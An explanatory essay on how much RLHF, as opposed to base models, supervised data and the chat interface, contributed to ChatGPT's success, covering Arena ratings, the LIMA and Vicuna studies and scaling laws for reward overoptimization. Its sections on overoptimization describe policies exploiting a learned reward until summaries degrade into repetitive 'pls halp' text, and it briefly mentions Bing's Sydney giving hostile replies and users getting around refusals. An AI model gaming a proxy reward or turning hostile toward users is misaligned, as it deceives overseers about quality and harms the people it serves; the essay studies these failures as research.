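Style still has value. As Lambert argues, the style of an explanation is closely tied to its content, and bestselling books often retell known material in a better way. His example from chatbots is Meta's Llama 3, which did very well on Arena and which many people found more fun and more succinct than other models of its time. Its success suggests that voters don't always reward length.

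He also compares two versions of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's assistant, one trained with SFT alone and one trained with SFT and then DPO. When asked what RLHF is, the SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gave much the same information at greater length, in numbered points with bold headings. The second answer is easier to scan, but someone who wanted a quick definition might well prefer the first. A single quality score can't capture this difference, because which answer is better depends on what the reader needs.

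Lambert qualifies his defense. He criticizes papers from 2023 and 2024 in which models with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on AI-judged tests, because those models did not perform as well in ordinary use. He also quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team faced this tradeoff and chose a version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning over the ones that scored highest with AI judges of chat. Style therefore adds to an answer's value when it helps the reader, but it is a poor reason to accept losses in other abilities.

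### Rankings and AI judges in 2026

Arena remains widely cited, and other researchers have extended its method to more specialized work. *DSArena* (2026) describes blind votes on complete data analyses. Voters also give their reasons, which can help show whether they chose a report for its analysis or its presentation.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that Arena voters' standards change. They analyzed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that stayed the same. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's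 share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

Comparisons between models therefore tracked improvement much better than judgments of whether an answer was good enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, a gap of roughly 220 rating points. Yet voters called both answers bad about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). Ratings can rise while users remain about as dissatisfied as before, so a feeling that chatbots have stopped improving is weak evidence that progress has stopped.

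AI judges are now common in training as well as testing. *FairJudge* (2026) describes them as a practical approach to both, and the Apertus and Rufus-Air projects used them for both. Results can be circular if similar models choose the preferred answers in training and then judge the finished chatbot, because any preference they share will look like an improvement. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of AI judges and more concrete measures of how well post-training had worked.

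### Separating RLHF from the rest of a rating

A higher Arena rating is good evidence that people prefer a model's answers to their own requests, but public rankings rarely include the same model before and after RLHF. Starling Beta, a small open model from March 2024, is an exception. Its developers further trained an existing chatbot, OpenChat, using only a reward model and PPO. According to Lambert, it moved up 10 places on Arena. Its answers also got longer, in a way that Lambert thinks helped readers.

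Supervised fine-tuning alone can also produce a large rise. Zheng and colleagues made Vicuna without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA base models on conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that people had shared online.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna 7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
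| Vicuna 7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not disclosed | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Training on about 3,000 conversations raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score more than halfway from LLaMA's to GPT-3.5's, but barely changed its knowledge score. Using 77 times as much data then raised the knowledge score by almost 10 points, with almost no further gain on MT-Bench. Most of the MT-Bench gain evidently came from learning to answer like an assistant.

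RLHF still deserves some indirect credit for Vicuna's result, because Vicuna imitated answers from ChatGPT, which had been trained with RLHF. But a developer who starts from a base model and reports only the final chatbot's score could easily credit RLHF with a gain that a few thousand good examples would have produced. A fairer test would compare the SFT and RLHF versions of one model and report how often voters chose each when the answers were of similar length.

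## How much of the gain was due to RLHF, and how much to other causes

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of ChatGPT with a version trained without RLHF. The best substitute is the series of models it sold along the way, which differ in base model, training and how people could use them.

| Model | Released | Base model | Post-training | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | GPT-3 | None | Paid service for developers |
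| text-davinci-001 | Early 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised | Paid service for developers |
| text-davinci-002 | First half of 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | Paid service for developers |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, then PPO | Paid service for developers |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, then PPO, with dialogues | Free website |

OpenAI's main commercial models for most of 2022, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, learned from human ratings without any reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that OpenAI trained them with a supervised method it called FeedME. The models imitated answers that people had written, along with model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

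### The stronger base model

Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, OpenAI changed the base model but kept the same post-training method. Ye and colleagues tested six models from the family on 21 datasets, with tasks such as finding names in a text or deciding whether one sentence implies another. On most tasks, text-davinci-001 was weaker than every other model except plain GPT-3. According to *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, text-davinci-002 could also reason through a problem in written steps, whereas text-davinci-001 did this poorly, sometimes worse than a much smaller model trained on code.

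Fu suspects that GPT-3.5 learned to reason in steps from the computer code in its training data. OpenAI had collected 159 gigabytes of code for an earlier programming model, equal to about 28% of GPT-3's training data. Google's PaLM, which had also trained on code, could reason in steps too. Fu calls this a correlation. GPT-3.5 also had newer training text and could handle longer inputs, and it may have been a different size. In 2024 John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he knew of no public experiments that varied the amount of code and measured the effect on reasoning. There is strong evidence that the base model improved, but much less that code was the reason.

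A better base model was not enough to make a good product, even with the post-training methods OpenAI already used. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Schulman recalled that the first versions fine-tuned to follow instructions sometimes gave amazing answers but also made things up and occasionally wrote something "pretty unhinged". OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

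### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

The closest test of RLHF alone is the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, because both came from the same base model and only the later one was trained with PPO. Ye and colleagues found the two comparable on most tasks, though text-davinci-003 was worse overall at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the prompt contained no examples, however, text-davinci-003 was the best of the six models tested at judging sentence meaning, so RLHF may have helped there by drawing out abilities the model already had.

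One of the datasets contains 331 laptop reviews, and the model has to identify the reviewer's opinion of a particular feature in each. The table shows accuracy with and without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI began selling to developers in March 2023.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base model) | 93.2% | 97.0% |
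| text-davinci-001 | 85.3% | 83.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.7% | 90.5% |

The differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are small enough to be due to chance. With three examples, the base model beat both by about 11 points, though Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 samples per dataset. They tested the later models on at least 1,000, or on the whole dataset when it was as small as this one. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost 5 points from the examples. This is slight evidence against Fu's impression in December 2022, before researchers could run ChatGPT on standard benchmarks, that it had lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

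These results seem to conflict with Scale AI's test on Yelp reviews, in which text-davinci-003 was far better without examples. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Ye and colleagues collected many prompts for each dataset and kept the three that worked best. This helps a model that is easily confused by plain requests, and so hides much of what RLHF might have improved. It's a reasonable way to measure ability, but it poorly reflects how a model responds to ordinary users, who type whatever comes to mind.

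Other differences also complicate the comparison. OpenAI said it trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the two models may have had different training data. OpenAI may also have mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage, as it did for InstructGPT. Text-davinci-002 had lost some of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and Fu thinks this mixing, rather than RLHF itself, helped text-davinci-003 recover part of it.

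FeedME is the biggest complication, because imitating only top-rated answers can have much the same effect as reinforcement learning. In the earlier toy case, a model gives answer A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If labelers give the top mark to every C, half of the Bs and none of the As, the top-rated answers are half B and half C. A model that imitates these perfectly has an average reward of 1.5, up from 0.4, at a KL divergence of 1.26 nats. The exact RLHF solution with β at 0.5 is only slightly better, with an average reward of 1.62 at 1.21 nats. The first large improvement doesn't require RLHF, though RLHF can go further because a reward model can still score one top-rated answer above another.

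This helps explain why the two commercial models differed so little, even though raters in the InstructGPT paper preferred the final model to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. The paper's SFT model had learned only from written demonstrations, while text-davinci-002 had also learned from highly rated samples. The paper also measured which answers people liked, mostly on open-ended requests, while Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks with a fixed answer. RLHF could easily make answers much more likable without making them much more accurate.

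### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF was "not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. This was part of his defense against the charge that his RLHF work had sped up the development of dangerous AI.

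Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with most of that success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

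Christiano pointed out that ChatGPT also had a much better base model, so Habryka was wrong to call RLHF the only substantial difference. Christiano considered the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 real but modest. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that didn't know how good language models had become. He also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

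Christiano and Habryka were partly answering different questions. Christiano compared RLHF with the best alternative developers would otherwise have used, whereas Habryka started by comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3. A method can greatly improve a product even if a substitute would have worked nearly as well. Christiano also thought that somebody would have adopted RLHF eventually, and that his own work mainly made this happen sooner.

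Habryka's better argument was that RLHF gave developers more control over a chatbot's behavior. He expected good supervised data to be much harder to produce, and supervised training to be less effective at preventing the offensive remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. Another participant guessed that RLHF was only modestly better than SFT at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about its worst answers, which accuracy tests like those of Ye and colleagues hardly measure.

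Habryka soon thought he had evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. In February 2023, it became notorious for hostile replies to its users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it by supervised learning without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one.

This was a guess, and even if it was right, the comparison would be poor. OpenAI said only that Bing used a next-generation model that Microsoft had customized for search. The chatbot therefore probably had a different base model from ChatGPT, and it could read web pages, some of which users had written to provoke it. Others in the discussion pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not, although text-davinci-002 had no RLHF either. That suggests careless training more than a limit of supervised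 learning. Sydney is a good example of what can go wrong with a powerful model, but we can't tell from it how much RLHF would have helped.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money once they compared definitions. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. These were guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, and Christiano still disagreed.

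### The chat format and the free website

The people who built ChatGPT mostly played down its technical novelty. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *MIT Technology Review* in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as the earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been on sale to developers for almost a year. Liam Fedus said that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT. He must have meant the later GPT-3.5 versions of InstructGPT. He also said that adding conversations to the data had "a big positive impact". Heaven called RLHF the chatbot's "secret sauce". Leike said that they didn't know what had made ChatGPT spread so fast.

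Their account is credible on what changed in the training, which they knew first-hand, but weaker on why the public responded as it did. They also had some reason to be modest, since OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview that posed no new risks.

The chat format also improved the training data. Schulman explained that OpenAI's earlier instruction data came from a vague task, roughly to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which confused both the labelers and the model. People already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so their examples and rankings for chat were more consistent, and the resulting model had a more coherent personality. Some of the benefit of the chat format therefore reached users through SFT and RLHF, and one can't credit it to the interface or the training alone.

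Schulman's comparison with text-davinci-003 also casts doubt on one of Fu's conclusions. Fu credited RLHF with ChatGPT's habit of declining questions outside its knowledge, and called this the most amazing part of the method. But text-davinci-003 had also been trained with PPO, and Schulman said it was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at knowing its limitations. He thought that with a chat interface it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. Much of ChatGPT's advantage in recognizing its limitations therefore probably came from the conversational data.

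Human preferences produced some behavior that nobody had written into the training. Leike's example was ChatGPT's stock phrase about being a language model trained by OpenAI, which emerged because raters ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the model also learned from people's preferences to refuse many requests. This supports Habryka's view that RLHF was useful for control, although Agarwal added that users could easily get around the refusals.

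A free website can make an existing technology seem new. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, which introduced most people to the web in 1994 although browsers had existed since 1990. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had used text-davinci-002 for small Turing tests and found the results unimpressive. On the day ChatGPT came out, this user thought it was clearly better at dialogue. Another participant thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying and with a worse interface. These impressions are compatible because the two users were comparing ChatGPT with different models. Text-davinci-003 was only two days older than ChatGPT, and few people had tried it.

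The interface can't explain everything either. Fedus told Heaven he knew the odds were against ChatGPT because so many general-purpose chatbots had already failed. Those chatbots had conversational interfaces but much weaker models. GPT-3.5 was a strong model, but it had no free website until ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's success required both the model and the interface, it makes little sense to divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared this to a company whose two founders would each have given up without the other.

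### How far supervised fine-tuning goes alone

Christiano's claim about good dialogues is easier to test than claims about what caused a public sensation. When Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning, Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. A model has trouble matching such answers exactly, even when they are excellent. He would have wanted several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and the model then learned from the edited versions, which he described as looking "a bit more like RL". So he agreed with Christiano that reinforcement learning was replaceable, but thought the replacement would also need repeated human feedback on the model's output.

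In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model through a single round of fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from a public collection of language tasks. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts.

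| Compared with | Other model's post-training | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | SFT and RLHF | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | Not stated | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46% |
| GPT-4 | SFT and RLHF | 43% |

This is an impressive result for 1,000 examples, but it is weak evidence about RLHF. The percentages include ties, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time. Each model in the table had a different base model. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledged that the group that wrote these had contact with the group that wrote training examples. They also left Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters out of the training data, so LIMA probably learned to write long answers, which raters tend to prefer.

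LIMA's data also reflected human preferences, even though the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning. For each Stack Exchange question, Zhou and colleagues took the top answer, and only if the site's users had given it a strongly positive score. As with FeedME, people's judgments determined what the model would imitate.

The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowdworkers still tended to prefer LIMA. In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the training answers for quality raised the average score from a ChatGPT grader by half a point on a six-point scale, while increasing the number of examples alone did not help. A developer who compares RLHF with an SFT model trained on mediocre demonstrations could therefore easily overestimate the value of RLHF. But Zhou and colleagues did not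 apply RLHF to LIMA, so their study can't show that it would have added little.

LIMA was less reliable with harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it had particular trouble when the intent was implicit. The training set contained only 13 examples of harmful requests, so more of them might have helped. Still, Habryka had expected supervised training to fall short here.

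URIAL, another project, got assistant-like answers by prompting a base model, without any fine-tuning. *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, quotes a passage that describes the evidence behind URIAL as strong support for LIMA's conclusions. As with GPT-3, prompting can evidently provide a good part of the benefit of post-training, and it should provide more with a better base model.

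*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave a reason to distrust such successes. It argued that small open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had copied its confident style but not its ability, and that people who judged the answers by reading them had trouble noticing this. Vicuna's results only partly support this argument, since its knowledge score rose once it was trained on enough conversations. The warning also applies to RLHF, because the same raters who overrate an imitator can overrate a model trained to please them.

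### Adding preference training to a fine-tuned model

For a while after ChatGPT, many developers believed that SFT was enough. Lambert recalls that this view was especially popular among open projects, which couldn't afford the $100,000 to $1 million that preference data might cost. These projects also failed to benefit from preference training at first, partly for technical reasons. DPO appeared in May 2023, but no clearly successful model used it until the autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. After that, preference training became a standard part of any serious open release. When it produced no gains in 2023, this was therefore often because developers had not yet learned to use it.

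The later experiments that measured the same model before and after preference training gave mixed results. Apertus made clear benchmark gains, but Rufus-Air changed little in mathematics or instruction following. Olmo 3 improved with DPO but not with further imitation, which is some evidence that good supervised data would not do as well as preference training. But Olmo 3 had already been through extensive SFT, so more imitation may have had little left to add. None of the three projects used new human comparisons for this stage, so they test learning from preferences more than human feedback.

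The quality of the data may matter more than the algorithm. The 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues found that PPO had advantages over DPO, but that better preference data made a bigger difference than the choice between them. Lambert expects preference training to improve mainly the style of answers, as it did for Tülu 3, with a smaller gain in capabilities. The summary in the Manning edition of his book adds that RLHF improves benchmark results as well as style, but that too much of it can harm other abilities.

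In 2024, Patel noted that the current version of GPT-4 was rated about 100 points above the original. Schulman said that most of the gain came from post-training, and listed more and better data, different kinds of annotation, and further rounds of releasing a model and collecting feedback. He didn't say how much came from reinforcement learning. But if post-training could add that much to a model that had already been through SFT and RLHF, the early chatbots fell well short of what their base models made possible.

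### The case for elicitation

LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis as a general explanation for its results. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

Lambert accepts the first half more readily than the second. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a chassis and an engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. On this view, the base model mostly determines the limit on performance, but getting close to it takes a great deal of work. Post-training can therefore be very valuable without adding any new ability,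 which dismissive accounts of RLHF tend to miss.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task. The task-specific models did far better on school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. Learning to sound like an assistant evidently left a lot of ability unused, so the small size of LIMA's dataset does not show that all post-training is superficial. The result is still compatible with the broader view that post-training elicits abilities a model already has, because 1,000 problems are too few to teach much mathematics from nothing.

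GPT-4's exam scores and Anthropic's programming results are good evidence that RLHF drew out abilities the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 already had. Plain GPT-3 is an extreme case. Ye and colleagues found that on most of the datasets they checked, it often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a word such as "Answer", which can't have taught it the task. GPT-3 also learned to label names and parts of speech from three examples, though examples helped much less on tasks that required inference.

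A gain is evidence that training did more than elicit an existing ability only if the base model can't produce the same result in many tries, and the number of tries required is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who lets it try 100 times has only a 1% chance of seeing a solution, and would need almost 7,000 tries for an even chance. If training then makes the model solve the problem every time, one could say that it elicited a very rare behavior or that it created a usable ability, though the second description is more accurate for a user.

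Improvement on problems unlike those used in training would be stronger evidence that training had built something new. Lambert points out that when developers now train a base model by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, it reasons at length and also scores higher on other reasoning tests. He thinks this refutes the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a change that improves performance on unfamiliar problems is more than a change of format. It's less clear that the result refutes the view that training only draws out existing abilities, since the base model may already have been capable of the reasoning steps. The result is also weak evidence about the original ChatGPT, because these models learned from automatic checks and had far more training than InstructGPT.

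## Why optimizing a learned reward stops helping

OpenAI saw training against a reward model go wrong well before it built InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used SFT, a reward model and PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts. The method worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size.

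The researchers then trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more, even though the reward model's scores predicted further improvement. Eventually, summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The most heavily trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It summarized posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a lost job in nearly the same words. Most of these summaries described somebody as stubborn, all contained three question marks in a row, and several ended with "pls halp". This model was about 250 nats from the SFT model, while the models OpenAI used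 for its main results were only 14 to 18 nats from it.

The same problem occurs with measures that aren't learned. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on the words a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

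### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring this effect precisely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold-standard model's scores along the way.

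They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but it still changes the probability of each answer the user might see. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided that no two answers tie. The results were simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

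best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

The number a describes how fast the gold reward would rise if the proxy's errors didn't get worse during optimization, and b describes how fast those errors get worse. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × exp(a/b − 1). The table uses the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

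| d | KL divergence in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The first quarter of the divergence needed to reach the peak brings three quarters of the gain. At twice the peak's distance, the gain is gone. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, so the fall is gentler. These numbers are only illustrative, since reaching 25 nats with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Proxies that visibly failed within the 60,000 answers Gao and colleagues tried, about 10 nats, must have had a larger b relative to a.

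The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

The pattern holds for averages over many prompts, but results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Few people would prefer the pothole to the sponge, so the gold model is also a flawed substitute for a person.

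### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. As proxy size increased, the coefficients a and b changed smoothly for best-of-n, while for reinforcement learning a stayed about the same and b fell. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on four times as many different ones helped substantially. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. In earlier work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it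 by about 1.8.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Two sizes are too few to be confident about this trend, but if it holds for other models, the same reward model will add less to a better starting model. This may be one reason why preference training brings smaller gains now than it did for GPT-3.

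The KL penalty gave surprisingly little protection against overoptimization. At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

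KL divergence is also a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-n, because PPO has a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold reward.

Two kinds of error probably contribute to these results. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, selecting high scores partly selects for high noise. When quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. This slows progress but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to a second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long ones.

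### Diminishing returns from a perfect reward

A perfect reward model would prevent the fall, but the gains would still shrink. Suppose that the quality of the starting model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). Applied to a normal curve, this shifts the whole curve upward by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the square of the shift divided by 2σ². For a KL divergence of K, the average quality therefore rises by

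gain = σ × √(2K)

No policy with the same divergence can do better. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, even though every score is correct.

Best-of-n comes close to this bound. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, so the bound is √3.67, or 1.92 standard deviations.

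| Answers drawn | KL divergence in nats | Average gain, in standard deviations | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Three extra answers bring a gain of 1.03 standard deviations. Going from 1,000 answers to 10,000 brings only another 0.61.

Rewards often don't follow a normal distribution. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula that doesn't assume they do. The best policy's gain in average reward equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the old model to the new and one from the new to the old. In the earlier toy case with three possible answers and β = 1, these are 0.34 and 0.28 nats, which add up to the 0.62 rise in average reward. They also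 showed how to estimate the largest possible gain before training, using only the starting model's answers.

They then compared real methods with this limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Some of the leveling off in practice therefore comes from inefficient training, which better algorithms could improve.

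The square-root bound sets no ceiling on gains. With a perfect reward, a developer could keep moving the policy and keep gaining, though more and more slowly. The normal curve has no upper end, but a simple question may have a best possible answer that the model already gives. A better base model can give results beyond the bound because all its answers start from a higher level.

### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

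Real reward models learn from a limited number M of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and the KL budget K.

Their model is a simple game of selection. There is a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, picked without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. The policy sees the comparisons and the prompt, then chooses an answer. Its average gain over a policy that ignores quality is at most

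σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The proof deals with the two limits separately. The KL limit is the square-root bound again, and the data limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM answers, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n.

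The researchers also showed that a developer can come close to the bound. Comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and gives their complete order. The policy can then choose the best relevant answer in the group, as far as its KL budget allows. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so with large budgets this strategy achieves at least about 71% of the upper bound. Similar results hold when raters make random mistakes of the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes, although averaging out the mistakes may take more comparisons.

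Suppose a developer has 33,000 comparisons, about one for each prompt in InstructGPT's reward model data, and every answer is relevant (p = 1). The data limit is then √(2 × 11.1), or 4.71 standard deviations. With 330,000 comparisons it is √(2 × 13.4), or 5.18, so ten times the data raises the limit by about a tenth. OpenAI got several pairs from each ranking, so it started with more than 33,000 comparisons, and a tenfold increase would have raised its limit by an even smaller proportion.

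The calculation is sensitive to p. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the same tenfold increase raises the bound from 2.90 to 3.60, or by 24%. More data helps more when each comparison provides little information about other prompts.

The formula also suggests how far to optimize. Once K passes ln(pM), moving the policy further can't raise the upper bound and may do harm if the proxy is imperfect. In the example with p = 1, that point is roughly 10 or 11 nats.

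To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward.

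The table shows how well four curves fit the results for the smallest proxy when the labels contain no errors. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in line with | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

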